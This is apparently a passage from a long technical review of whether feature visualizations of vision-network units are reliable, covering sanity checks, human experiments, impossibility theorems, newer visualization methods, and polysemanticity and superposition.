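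Checking A against photographs is much more informative. Suppose a tampered unit has a picture that never matches its top natural images, and one untampered unit in twenty also shows a mismatch. If A's picture matches, the inspector can rule out tampering. If it doesn't, the chance of tampering rises from 1% to about 17%, which is enough to justify looking at the wiring.

A bug in the visualization software, or a general failure of the method on this kind of network, would probably spoil many pictures at once, so 999 true pictures make either explanation unlikely.

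But that reasoning depends on having checked the 999 pictures against something other than each other. In the permuted layer, a single classifier affects every output, and the pictures still look varied, sharp and specific to their units. Photographs can reveal an error that affects every synthetic image, but comparing the pictures with one another cannot, because they all come from searches through synthetic images.

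## Do visualizations mislead in networks nobody has tampered with?

A network might treat synthetic images differently from photographs even if nobody has added a fooling circuit, because ordinary training uses only photographs and leaves its response to synthetic images to chance. Geirhos and colleagues therefore tested whether a visualization of a class and photographs of that class activate the same units as they pass through an untampered Inception V1. They call the test a sanity check, meaning that a trustworthy method must pass it, though passing doesn't prove that a method is trustworthy.

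### How the check works

The check uses units in the last layer, because each of them has a known class. For the feather unit, it goes as follows:

1. Make several visualizations of the unit.
2. Feed each one back into the network like an ordinary photograph and record the activations in every layer.
3. Record the activations for photographs of feathers and for photographs of other classes.
4. In each layer, measure how similar the activations are for two photographs of the same class (s_same), for two photographs of different classes (s_diff), and for a photograph and a visualization of the same class (s_vis).
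5. Rescale s_vis so that 1 means "as similar as two photographs of the same class" and 0 means "as similar as two photographs of different classes":

(s_vis − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff)

Suppose that in some layer s_same is 0.40, s_diff is 0.30 and s_vis is 0.32. The rescaled value is then 0.02 / 0.10 = 0.2, which is much closer to the different-class level than to the same-class level.

The similarity measure is Spearman's rank correlation. It ranks all the values in a layer for each image and measures how well the two rankings agree, from 1 for identical rankings through 0 for unrelated ones to −1 for opposite ones. If a photograph brings four units to 9, 5, 2 and 0, and a visualization brings the same units to 90, 40, 30 and 1, the correlation is 1 because their order is the same. A visualization therefore can't fail the check just by activating units more strongly, which matters because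 Borowski and colleagues found that synthetic images almost always activated a channel about ten times as strongly as natural ones. Geirhos and colleagues got the same results with two other measures, cosine similarity and Pearson correlation.

They picked 10 of the 1,000 classes at random and made 10 visualizations for each. They left out photographs the network had misclassified. Comparing every pair of photographs from different classes in ImageNet's validation set alone would have taken about 1,800 years of computing, so they compared only a sample of the pairs.

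The rescaled similarity was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network's layers, meaning that a visualization of a class resembled photographs of that class about as little as photographs of unrelated classes did. The similarity rose in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization "does not explain how neural networks process natural images".

### Does different processing make a picture false?

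The conclusion depends on the premise that the network processes a good visualization much as it processes a photograph. Geirhos and colleagues accept that the two may differ in low-level features such as edges. But the similarity stays low well into the middle layers, where they would expect a good visualization of a cat to activate some of the same units as a photograph of one, such as units for paws.

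A visualization can score 0 and still contain features of its class. Photographs of different classes share natural lighting, smooth backgrounds and ordinary colours, which raise s_diff and which a synthetic image may mostly lack. Suppose that being photographs contributes 0.30 to the similarity of any two photographs, and that sharing a class adds another 0.10. A visualization with all the features of its class but only two thirds of the general photographic qualities would reach 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30. This equals s_diff, so the check would give it a 0. Comparing photographs of one class with visualizations of another, which the published check doesn't do, would help to separate the two contributions. If feather photographs resembled feather visualizations more than pizza visualizations, the feather visualizations would contain something specific to feathers, however unlike photographs they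 were.

Differences in where features appear may also lower the score. The largest layer that Geirhos and colleagues compared has 802,816 values, or 64 channels at 112 × 112 positions each, so their correlation compares activations position by position. The same feather in a different corner of the image counts as a difference. Photographs of a class also vary in position, but their main objects tend to be near the centre, while optimizing an image for a last-layer unit does little to centre anything. Later layers have coarser maps, so position matters less there, which could account for some of the rise in the last third. Averaging each channel over its positions before comparing would show how much of the rise position explains.

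Even with a perfect measure of similarity, the result would not by itself show that a picture is misleading. A pencil sketch of a cat probably activates early layers very differently from a photograph of a cat. But a person who saw the sketch as the visualization of the cat unit would correctly conclude that the unit responds to cats, so the picture would be true by the definition of an honest unit.

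The result casts more doubt on a different conclusion, that the network recognizes cats by the features in the picture. If real cats and synthetic ones activate different units in the middle layers, the network may not rely on the picture's whiskers and stripes when it classifies a photograph. Taken literally, the statement by Geirhos and colleagues is about this conclusion, since it concerns how networks process images. The check does not prove that most visualizations show the wrong thing.

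The last third of the network gives some evidence that the visualizations show the right thing. Unit A in the fooling circuit responds to feathers, but its visualization is a donut. The layers before the circuit would process that picture as a donut, so if the same check were run on it, its similarity to feather photographs would probably stay near 0 through all the layers. In the untampered network, the similarity rose, as it should if the visualizations show roughly the right class. Geirhos and colleagues caution that a higher correlation in late layers doesn't mean the activations came about by the same path. That matters for understanding how the network works, but not for knowing what the unit responds to.

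### Unfamiliar images as an explanation

An anonymous reviewer asked whether visualizations fail simply because they are unlike the images the network was trained on. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues recalculated s_same and s_diff using photographs from ImageNet-V2 and NINCO. ImageNet-V2 differs only slightly from the training images, though standard models are about 10 to 15% less accurate on it. NINCO differs much more because it contains unfamiliar objects. If unfamiliarity alone lowered similarity, two NINCO photographs of the same class should also have had much less similar activations than two ordinary ImageNet photographs.

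On both collections, two photographs of the same class were still far more similar to each other than a photograph was to a visualization, except in the last few layers. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that either unfamiliarity plays no role or visualizations are much further from ImageNet than NINCO is.

The second possibility seems likely. NINCO consists of photographs, and the simple classifier in the fooling circuit could tell visualizations from photographs more than 99% of the time. The control also compares NINCO photographs only with each other. Two unfamiliar images can produce similar activations even if the network processes both very differently from familiar images. A control closer to the original comparison would compare ordinary photographs with sketches or paintings of the same classes. If the sketches also scored near 0 in the first two thirds of the layers, the check would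 be detecting images that aren't photographs, whether or not they are good pictures of a class.

But if the search always leads to images that the network processes abnormally, anyone deciding whether to rely on visualizations has to allow for that, even if the cause is that the images are unfamiliar.

### What the check can miss

A misleading visualization can pass the check. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of training data in which all cows stand on grass. Suppose a unit responds to the grass and not to the cow, but its visualization shows a realistic cow on grass. The network would process this picture much like real photographs of cows, so the picture would pass, and a viewer would wrongly conclude that the unit detects cows.

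They also point out that a unit's top natural images pass by definition, since they are photographs. In effect, images do better on the check the more they resemble photographs. A method that returned a photograph from the training set would do very well, even where photographs are ambiguous, as with the dog and the tennis ball.

The evidence is also narrow. It comes from one visualization method and one network, and Geirhos and colleagues say that other networks might give different results. They report averages over the 10 classes, which could hide a class whose visualizations do much better or worse than the rest. They checked only last-layer units, even though people mostly need visualizations for units in earlier layers. One could adapt the check to channel 4 of a middle layer by comparing how the layers before it respond to its visualization and to its top natural images, but this would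 lose the main advantage of the last layer, which is that each unit's class is known.

### What people can learn from the pictures

Experiments with people test the visualizations of earlier layers more directly. If a picture misleads people about a unit, they should do badly when they use it to predict the unit's response to photographs. In the main experiment by Borowski and colleagues, without reference images, participants did little better than guessing. With synthetic images they were right 82% of the time, so nearly all of their improvement over guessing came from the images. They did even better with natural images, and were also more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster per correct answer.

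A follow-up with 10 experts and 13 non-experts found no significant difference between the groups. With nine strongly and nine weakly activating reference images, as in the main experiment, accuracy was 72% for synthetic images and 91% for natural ones. The advantage of natural images therefore doesn't depend on participants being unfamiliar with neural networks.

Some channels did much worse than the average. For one of the 45 channels in the main experiment, only 4 of 10 participants chose correctly with synthetic images, while 9 of 10 did with natural ones. The synthetic images for that channel may give people no useful information, even though nobody tampered with the network. But this is weak evidence, because if every channel had the same 82% success rate, there would still be about a 15% chance that at least one of the 45 would do this badly. Four correct answers out of ten are also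 consistent with guessing, whereas a picture that made people confidently expect the wrong thing should push them well below 50%. For another channel the pattern was reversed, with 4 correct answers for natural images and 9 for synthetic ones.

*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested Olah and colleagues' claim that optimization isolates the causes of a unit's activation. Someone who knows that a unit responds to the dog in an image and not to the tennis ball should be able to predict that covering the dog will lower the activation more than covering the ball.

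They took photographs that strongly activated a unit of Inception V1 and made two copies of each, with a square of 90 × 90 pixels covering part of the image. In one copy, the square was where it lowered the activation most, and in the other where it lowered it least. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the unit more strongly. The experiment covered 18 randomly chosen units from nine layers. Each of five groups of 50 online participants saw a different kind of reference image:

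| Reference images | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Synthetic | 67% |
| Natural, natural and synthetic mixed, or natural with all but the most important patch blurred | 66–67% |

Every kind of reference image helped a little, and the differences between them were not significant. If synthetic images isolated causes better than photographs do, this task should have shown it.

The task was hard for everyone, which limits what the result can show. Two of the researchers who designed the experiment did only 1 to 6 percentage points better than the online participants. Choosing the copy in which the main object is less hidden, without considering the unit, was right 63% of the time. The square covered about 16% of the image, so it often could not isolate a small feature, and the squares in the two copies could overlap. Participants tended to do better when the two copies' activations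 were further apart. A finer test might therefore find an advantage for synthetic images that this one missed, but there is no evidence of one yet.

In both experiments, visualizations from ordinary networks contained real information about what activates a unit, though usually no more than the top natural images did, and considerably less in the easier task. Neither experiment suggests that the visualizations are mostly false. Geirhos and colleagues say both papers found natural images more interpretable than visualizations. That is true for the task Borowski and colleagues used, which Zimmermann and colleagues repeated online with the same main result, but not for the task with covered images.

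Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the different paths in their sanity check may explain why natural images are more helpful. This is plausible but untested, since the check covered last-layer units and the experiments covered units in earlier layers. A direct test would run both on the same units and see whether people do worse on those whose visualizations take the most unusual paths.

### Do newer methods do better?

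The two experiments and the sanity check all used the 2017 method of Olah and colleagues, so their results may not hold for methods that keep the images closer to photographs.

A simple way to do this is to stop the search early. Borowski and colleagues tried stopping it once the activation matched that of the top natural images. The resulting pictures looked no more like photographs, had much less colour contrast and showed hardly any meaningful features. This is a problem for the countermeasure of searching only up to a threshold. An inspector might avoid triggering added silent units, and so avoid the false picture, but get one too vague to interpret.

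*Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) introduced a feature visualization method called MACO. Any image can be written as a sum of wave patterns, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (where its peaks and troughs fall). MACO holds the magnitudes constant and changes only the phases, so it can't fill the image with high-frequency static by strengthening the fine patterns. It works on large modern networks and doesn't need a second, generative network.

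Fixing the magnitudes excludes one kind of unnatural image but still allows many others. If someone scrambles the phases of a photograph, every magnitude stays the same, but the result looks like clouds or noise. It therefore seems too strong to say, as the paper does, that the fixed magnitudes ensure that the images lie in the space of natural images.

*VITAL* (2025) tries to match real images more closely. It uses sort matching because matching only the average and spread of the images' values would oversimplify them. Sort matching sorts two sets of values and moves each value towards the one with the same rank in the other set. VITAL's visualizations did better than MACO's when the network under study classified them. They also beat all the other methods' by a wide margin when CLIP, a separate model that links images with text, classified them. In two user studies, people found them more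 interpretable as descriptions of given labels or images.

These results are encouraging about recognizability, but they don't settle whether the images would pass the sanity check. The search for a class unit raises that class's score directly, so the network under study could classify a visualization correctly even if it were unrecognizable static. CLIP's classifications are better evidence because CLIP had no part in making the image, but they can't show whether the image took an unusual path through the network under study. MACO's developers validated it on their own benchmark, and *VITAL* notes that the field still lacks exhaustive benchmarks and clearly defined metrics. So it remains uncertain whether either method's images activate the early and middle layers as photographs do.

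Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) ran a more comparable test of MACO images in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*. For each photograph, they found the six units that contributed most to the classifier's prediction and used MACO to make one image that activated all six. They then fed this image to the classifier to see whether it preserved the features behind the original prediction. Top-1 accuracy was 92% with a ResNet-50 and 11% with a vision transformer, a newer type of network that processes an image as a set of patches.

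The transformer's accuracy rose to 99% when its original units were replaced with those of a sparse autoencoder, an added network that re-expresses a layer's activations so that only a few units are active at once. The failure therefore seems to have come more from the choice of units than from MACO. This is a warning for anyone who visualizes a transformer's own units, since a picture of the six most influential units usually failed to reproduce the decision they had contributed to. But the test compares only the final classifications. An image can lead to the right class after activating quite different units along the way, so success here is weaker evidence than a high score in every layer would be.

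The more closely a visualization copies photographs, the more it may also copy their coincidences, such as the grass under the cow, even if the method scores highly in every layer. It would then lose the advantage that Olah and colleagues claimed for optimization. The task with covered images is well suited to checking for this because it tests whether people can tell the cause of an activation from its surroundings. Zimmermann and colleagues gave each group of participants only one kind of reference image, so other researchers can test MACO or *VITAL* by adding a group and comparing it with the existing results.

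## When is a unit's visualization guaranteed to be reliable?

The false pictures described so far might be faults of one search method that a better search or a more skilled viewer could correct. To find out whether any such method could be reliable, Geirhos and colleagues worked out how much a viewer could learn about a unit from a perfect visualization.

### What the viewer has to predict

Their theory treats a unit as a function f. It takes an image x, whose d pixel values each lie between 0 and 1, and returns an activation between 0 and 1. The viewer receives four pieces of information:

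- x_max, the input with the highest activation
- x_min, the input with the lowest activation
- f_max, the highest activation
- f_min, the lowest activation

The viewer then has to predict f(x) for every other input. The viewer can use any rule, whether a formula or a person's judgement, as long as the same four pieces always lead to the same predictions. Geirhos and colleagues call such a rule a decoder and judge it by its largest error on any input.

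These conditions are more favourable to the viewer than those in practice. A real search for the input that activates the unit most may stop at a local maximum, and people often don't see the input that activates it least or the unit's activation for either input.

Proposition 1 in the paper shows that a viewer who always predicts the midpoint between f_min and f_max is never wrong by more than half the range. For example, if a unit's activations run from 0.2 to 0.8, the viewer predicts 0.5 for every input and is off by at most 0.3. This baseline ignores both images, so the images are useful for prediction only if the viewer can do better with them.

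### Two units with the same extremes

According to Theorem 1, no decoder can guarantee a better result for neural networks in general. For every decoder D and every unit f, there is another unit f′ with the same four pieces of information for which

maxₓ | f′(x) − D(x) | ≥ (f_max − f_min) / 2

where D(x) is the decoder's prediction for input x.

The proof uses only two functions, whose input is a single pixel value x between 0 and 1. The function f₁ is 0 up to x = 0.5 and 2x − 1 above that, while f₂ is 2x up to x = 0.5 and 1 above that.

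| x | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁(x) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| f₂(x) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both functions have a lowest activation of 0 at x = 0 and a highest activation of 1 at x = 1. The viewer receives the same information about both, so they must make the same prediction for x = 0.5. The true values are 0 and 1, so any prediction is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of the two functions.

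A network can easily contain both. The first is the neuron ReLU(2x − 1). The second is the neuron ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − 2x)), which takes its input from one other neuron.

The example has a gap because the extremes are tied. f₁ is at its lowest everywhere from 0 to 0.5, and f₂ is at its highest everywhere from 0.5 to 1. If the search returned x = 0.7 as the highest point of f₂, the viewer could tell the units apart. A slight tilt removes the ties. Let f₁ rise from 0 to 0.01 over the first half and then to 1, and let f₂ rise from 0 to 0.99 over the first half and then to 1. Both functions now have their only lowest point at x = 0 and their only highest point at x = 1, but they still give 0.01 and 0.99 at x = 0.5. Any single prediction for x = 0.5 is wrong by at least 0.49 for one of them, and a smaller tilt brings this minimum error arbitrarily close to 0.5.

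Geirhos and colleagues judge a viewer by the largest error for convenience, and state that average errors would give the same results up to constants. That doesn't follow automatically, because two functions can differ a lot in a tiny region and agree everywhere else, so a prediction could be badly wrong for one input and right for nearly all the others. But for networks in general, it is easy to find units that differ almost everywhere. One unit could be near 0 except for a narrow peak at x_max, and another could be near 1 except for a narrow dip at x_min. They have the same extremes but differ by nearly 1 on almost every input, so any decoder has an average error of nearly 0.5 on at least one of them.

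### An easier question

Theorem 2 shows that a viewer has no guarantee of success even when they only have to decide whether f(x) is closer to f_max or to f_min, rather than predict the exact activation. At x = 0.5, f₁ is at its lowest and f₂ is at its highest, but the viewer has to give the same answer for both.

The proof shows only that the viewer is wrong about at least one input. The unit with the peak and the unit with the dip give a much stronger result, because a viewer who is right about nearly every input for one of them is wrong about nearly every input for the other.

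### What the viewer could know in advance

A viewer who knows something about f beforehand can rule out some of the alternatives. Geirhos and colleagues went through increasingly strong assumptions and asked whether each would make the predictions reliable:

| What the viewer knows about the unit | Exact activation? | Activation within a chosen error? | Closer to highest or lowest? |
|---|---|---|---|
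| Nothing (a black box) | no | no | no |
| It belongs to a neural network | no | no | no |
| It belongs to a trained neural network | no | no | no |
| It has a known limit L on its steepness | no | no | only for small L |
| It is piecewise affine (made of flat or sloping straight pieces) | no | no | no |
| It is monotonic (it never falls, or never rises, as pixel values increase) | no | no | no |
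| It is convex (it never rises above a straight line between two of its points) | no | no | no |
| It is affine (a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant), with several inputs | no | no | no |
| It is affine, with one input | yes | yes | yes |
| It is constant | yes | yes | yes |

A "no" means that for every unit of that kind, apart from special cases such as constant units, another unit of the same kind has the same extremes but makes the viewer's prediction wrong. It doesn't mean that every prediction fails. No theorem could show that, because a viewer can always guess one particular function and be right whenever the unit is that function. A "yes" is much stronger, since it means that the viewer can work out every activation of every such unit exactly.

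Several of the "no" answers follow from f₁ and f₂, which are both monotonic and piecewise affine. The answer for trained networks depends on how Geirhos and colleagues define "trained", which is having the lowest possible expected loss on some distribution of inputs and labels. To get f₁, they choose x uniformly at random and label it 1 with probability f₁(x) and 0 otherwise. The best possible network for that data outputs exactly f₁(x), so knowing only that a network was trained on some distribution doesn't help. But people who study Inception V1 also know that it was trained on ImageNet photographs, and the theorem doesn't cover a viewer who uses that knowledge.

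Convexity does not halve the viewer's error, although Theorem 3 leaves that possibility open. The theorem guarantees only an error of at least a quarter of the range, based on the functions x and max(0, 2x − 1), which give 0.5 and 0 at x = 0.5. Moving the bend closer to 1 raises this bound. The functions x and max(0, 100x − 99) are also convex with the same extremes, but at x = 0.99 they give 0.99 and 0, so any prediction is wrong by at least 0.495 for one of them.

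### The exception for units that change slowly

The limit L, called a Lipschitz constant, is the most that the activation can change per unit of distance between two inputs. For a one-pixel input with a minimum activation of 0 at x = 0 and a maximum of 1 at x = 1, L = 1 allows only the straight line f(x) = x. With L = 1.25, the activation at x = 0.5 must lie between 0.375 and 0.625, so a prediction of 0.5 is off by at most 0.125. Once L reaches 2, both f₁ and f₂ are possible, and the viewer can do no better than predicting the midpoint. Theorems 4 and 5 state this condition in general form.

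The table's "only for small L" suggests that the viewer succeeds when L is small, but the paper has no theorem proving this. Even with L = 1.25, the activation at x = 0.5 could be 0.4 or 0.6, so the viewer can't tell which extreme is closer.

With more than one pixel, the exception disappears. The paper measures the distance between two images by the largest difference in any single pixel value. Consider two units that take two pixels, min(x₁, x₂) and max(x₁, x₂). Both give 0 when both pixels are black and 1 when both are white, and both have L = 1, the smallest value possible for a unit that covers the whole range. But if one pixel is black and the other is white, the first unit gives 0 and the second gives 1. (Mixing a little of the average of the two pixels into each unit removes the ties.)

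A small L guarantees that images close to the visualization have similar activations. For example, if activations run from 0 to 1 and L is 2, every image that differs from x_max by less than 0.25 in every pixel value has an activation above 0.5. But few photographs are likely to be that close to a visualization.

Slowly changing units may still be easier to interpret in practice. A lower L is connected with greater resistance to adversarial attacks, and *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) found that synthetic images helped people significantly more with an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than with an ordinary one. Natural images still helped far more than synthetic ones with both networks. The improvement with adversarial training fits the idea that smoother units have more informative visualizations, but it doesn't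 guarantee that those visualizations are reliable, and the silent-unit method also worked on an adversarially trained network.

### Why a weighted sum is not simple enough

A viewer generally can't work out an affine unit from its visualization, even though the unit is just a weighted sum. With one input, the viewer can, because the two extremes are two points on a line and so determine it. Theorem 8, the main positive result, establishes this and also covers constant units.

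With two inputs, two points are no longer enough. Consider these units:

g₁(x) = 0.99x₁ + 0.01x₂

g₂(x) = 0.01x₁ + 0.99x₂

The units g₁ and g₂ both have their lowest activation, 0, when both pixels are black and their highest, 1, when both are white. If only the first pixel is white, g₁ gives 0.99 and g₂ gives 0.01. So the viewer can't always recover a unit exactly when its lowest point has both pixels black, although the paper's proof treats this as a case in which the viewer can. Theorems 6 and 7 prove the same kind of failure with a different pair of extremes.

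Because pixel values are limited to the range 0 to 1, the search maximizes an affine unit's activation by setting every pixel with a positive weight to 1 and every pixel with a negative weight to 0. The image therefore shows the sign of each weight but not its size. An Inception V1 image has 150,528 pixel values, and a unit that depends almost entirely on one of them could have the same visualization as a unit that depends equally on all of them.

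In a remark, Geirhos and colleagues note that removing the limits or adding regularization could solve this problem for affine units. Suppose the search maximizes w · x − λ‖x‖², where w is the list of weights and the penalty discourages large pixel values. At the maximum, the gradient w − 2λx is zero, so

x = w / (2λ)

The visualization is now proportional to the weights. With λ = 0.5, it is (0.99, 0.01) for g₁ and (0.01, 0.99) for g₂, so the viewer can tell the two apart and read off their weights. In this case regularization makes the visualization more informative as well as better looking.

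This only works because the viewer knows the unit is affine. If the unit could have any shape, a penalty changes which point of the function the viewer sees, but the viewer still sees only one point. In an image network, the units that are affine in the pixels are mainly first-layer units before the ReLU, whose weights researchers can inspect directly anyway.

### Are the counterexamples realistic?

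These worst-case theorems prove that a troublesome unit exists, but not that training is likely to produce one. Geirhos and colleagues reply that their counterexamples are very simple functions, rather than contrived ones that a network would never learn, and that each can be extended to a large family of similar functions. They also concede that the training data may make such functions more or less likely. Finding out how likely would require knowing which functions training tends to produce on realistic data, and they leave this as an open problem.

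The reply is convincing for differences like the one between f₁ and f₂. Suppose x measures how clearly a dog is visible. Then f₁ doesn't respond to half-hidden dogs, while f₂ responds fully to them. Training could easily produce both. But neither unit is misleading, because both respond to dogs and a picture of a dog correctly shows this. The viewer just can't tell from the picture how much of the dog must be visible for the unit to respond.

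A unit whose visualization shows a donut but which responds to feathers is a more serious failure. The simplicity of f₁ and f₂ is not evidence that training produces such units. The theorems allow them because a network in general can compute almost anything away from its extremes. So the theory is a good reason to doubt predictions of exact activations in ordinary networks, but a much weaker reason to think their visualizations show the wrong thing.

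Other explanation methods have a similar limit. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) covers methods, such as LIME and SHAP, that credit a model's output to features of the input. For a broad class of these methods, it proves that two models can receive the same attribution even though raising a feature increases the output of one and decreases the output of the other. A test that relies on the attribution alone can then do no better than random guessing at telling the two apart. Some pair of different models will always share an attribution, as the paper notes, because an attribution is only a summary, and so is a visualization. In practice, it matters whether, and how often, models that share a summary differ in ways that people care about.

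### Why people can still predict some units

Geirhos and colleagues point out that Theorem 2 rules out only a guarantee, so it does not contradict the 82% success rate that Borowski and colleagues measured with synthetic images. A person's way of reading pictures can suit a particular unit. But Geirhos and colleagues add that for every unit on which it does better than chance, there is another on which it does worse than chance.

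One can construct such a counterpart by keeping a unit's extremes and reversing its other responses. Someone who was right about 82% of photographs for the original unit would then be right about only 18% for the counterpart. But we can't infer from this how common such units are. If reversed units were as common as ordinary ones in Inception V1, participants would have averaged about 50%. Geirhos and colleagues ask whether training on ImageNet tends to favour units that people read correctly, and the experiments suggest that it does, at least for this task.

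The task was also easy because it used only photographs from the extremes, and Borowski and colleagues warned that their result might not hold for less extreme ones. Zimmermann and colleagues later tested this with two versions of ResNet-50. They replaced the most extreme photographs with ones from around the 99th percentile of activations, which still activate a unit far more than most photographs do. With synthetic reference images, performance fell almost to chance, though for these networks it had already been fairly low, below 82%, with the most extreme photographs.

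This is roughly what one would expect from f₁ and f₂. Near x = 1 both have high activations, and a viewer who knows the highest point can predict them well. Farther away, knowing the highest point helps little. Zimmermann and colleagues found no sign of separate groups of activations; the distribution had one peak and tapered off smoothly. Separate groups could have meant that the less extreme photographs activated a unit for a different reason from the reference images, which would make the test unfair.

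Performance also dropped sharply when the reference images were photographs instead of synthetic images. Geirhos and colleagues explain that their theory extends to the natural images that activate a unit most, because two simple functions can share their five or ten highest points and still behave very differently, even close to those points. The units that were easiest with extreme photographs weren't reliably easy with less extreme ones. So someone who has read a unit correctly at its extremes still has to test how it responds to ordinary images.

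### A guarantee based on sampling

Guarantees are possible if the evidence includes more than the extremes. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied methods that choose a label for a neuron, such as "cat", from a fixed list. These methods record the neuron's activations on a set of images and pick the label that matches them best. Yan and colleagues assume that the list is finite and that the images are independent random samples from the distribution of interest. If the measure of a match is accuracy, the share of images on which label and neuron agree, then with probability at least 1 − δ the measured accuracy of every label on the list is within

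r = √( ln(2|C| / δ) / (2n) )

of its true accuracy, where |C| is the number of labels and n is the number of images. With 1,000 labels, 10,000 images and δ = 0.05, r is about 0.023, or 2.3 percentage points.

This guarantee needs no assumption about the neuron's shape, so it would hold for f₁, f₂ and even a unit with a fooling circuit. But it covers only images from the same distribution, and the best label on the list may still match the neuron poorly. In one of the paper's simulations, a neuron activates on 5% of images and a rare concept appears in 0.1% of them. The two agree on about 95% of images, mostly because the neuron is inactive and the concept is absent, but the concept appears in fewer than 2% of the images that activate the neuron. A measure that counts only the activating images would reveal the poor match, but it needs more data because only 5% of the sample would count.

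### What checked units imply about unchecked ones

Suppose an inspector has compared 50 units' visualizations with the units' responses to photographs and found all 50 visualizations accurate. For the fifty-first unit, the inspector has only the visualization. Theorem 1 still applies to that unit, so some alternative unit has the same extremes but different responses in between.

Knowing everything about the first 50 units wouldn't rule out the alternative. Two networks can share those 50 units exactly, with f₁ as the fifty-first unit in one and f₂ in the other. The inspector would have the same evidence in both cases. The 50 successes could make accurate pictures seem more likely in general, but only if the inspector assumes the fifty-first unit resembles the ones already checked.

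An inspector who has checked 50 units against photographs needs an assumption that also covers the fifty-first unit to certify its picture. The assumption could be about how the network is built, for example that every unit belongs to a class that viewers can read reliably. Checking the first 50 units would then be unnecessary. The inspector could instead choose the 50 units at random, as Yan and colleagues require for images, and estimate how many of the network's pictures are accurate, but the fifty-first could still be inaccurate.

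## If a unit's visualization is accurate, what does it say about the network?

Suppose an inspector has tested channel 4 on photographs and confirmed that it responds to dog snouts, as its picture suggests. The channel may still respond to things the picture doesn't show, and the network may recognize dogs well without it.

### Units with several meanings

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a unit of Inception V1, 4e:55, that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The unit is polysemantic, and its responses don't seem to come from anything cats and cars share. Its visualizations show whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts separately.

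When a unit responds to both cat faces and cars, a search that returns one image will usually show only one of them. If it shows a cat face, the image is accurate, but someone who labels the unit a cat detector will mistake its response to every car for a sign of a cat. Searching for several different images helps, though it only finds things that activate the unit strongly.

A unit's other uses matter most when the inspector tries to work out how units combine. If a unit with five meanings feeds another unit with five meanings, the connection between them has 25 possible meanings. An inspector who has seen only the cat face may think a connection from 4e:55 is about cats when the network uses it for cars.

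Units that respond to more than one pattern seem to be common in language models. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites work by Geva and colleagues in which neurons in a small language model responded to an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns each.

### More features than units

One explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, in which a layer represents more features (properties of the input, such as the presence of a wheel) than it has units. Olah and colleagues found an example in Inception V1, where one layer has a unit that detects cars from windows above wheels. The next layer has no such unit and spreads the car feature over several units that mainly detect dogs. If an accurate visualization of one of these units showed a dog, it would not reveal that the unit also carries information about cars.

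A layer can have polysemantic units without superposition. If one unit outputs "dog plus car" and another outputs "dog minus car", both are polysemantic, but the layer has two units for two features, so it doesn't need superposition.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to squeeze a list of features x into a shorter list of numbers h and then recover it:

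h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

In the smallest case, a single unit carries two features with weights of 1 and −1, so h = x₁ − x₂. With b at zero, the network works like this:

| Features present | h | Recovered x₁ | Recovered x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Second only | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network fails only when both features are present. If each appears independently in 5% of inputs, both appear in 0.25%, so the unit can carry a second feature with few errors. But a search for the unit's highest activation finds only the first feature, because the second produces the unit's lowest activation.

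With five equally important features and two units, the trained network arranged the features like the corners of a regular pentagon. The orientation of the pentagon is arbitrary, so we can turn it to put feature 1 in line with unit 1. Ignoring a small adjustment for the bias, the weights are then:

| Feature | Weight on unit 1 | Weight on unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.95 |
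| 3 | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| 4 | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| 5 | 0.31 | −0.95 |

Among inputs with one feature, feature 1 activates unit 1 most and feature 2 activates unit 2 most. An inspector who visualized both units with such inputs would have an accurate picture of every unit in the layer but would miss three of the five features. A search that could combine features would show features 1, 2 and 5 for unit 1 and features 2 and 3 for unit 2, but would still miss feature 4.

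The feature a unit responds to most strongly also need not be the one that matters most to later layers. In networks trained to compute absolute values, Elhage and colleagues found neurons that responded strongly to one feature and weakly to another. In their example, the neuron's input weights are 2 and −½ (the minus sign means it responds to negative values of the second feature), and its output weights are ½ and 2. Multiplying the weights along each path gives 1 and −1, so both features affect the output equally strongly. But nearly all of the neuron's top inputs would contain the first feature, and an inspector who compared those inputs with the neuron's visualization would find that they matched.

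Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far their results generalize to real networks. But they note a similarity to language models, where many neurons seem to have one meaning at their highest activations and others at lower ones.

### Do selective units matter more?

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, ablated units by setting their activations to zero, to test whether units that strongly prefer one class matter more than others. They measured this preference, called class selectivity, as

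(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class it responds to most and μ_rest is its average on all other classes. A unit that averages 8 on dogs and 2 on everything else scores 0.6, and a unit that responds only to dogs scores 1.

Morcos and colleagues ablated units one at a time in three networks and recorded how much the error on test images rose. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the rise in error was 0.095, close to zero. In an 11-layer network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less, though nearly all of this effect came from early layers. Selective units did not matter more in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet either. They concluded that methods that look for a single unit's optimal input, such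 as activation maximization, "may be misleading".

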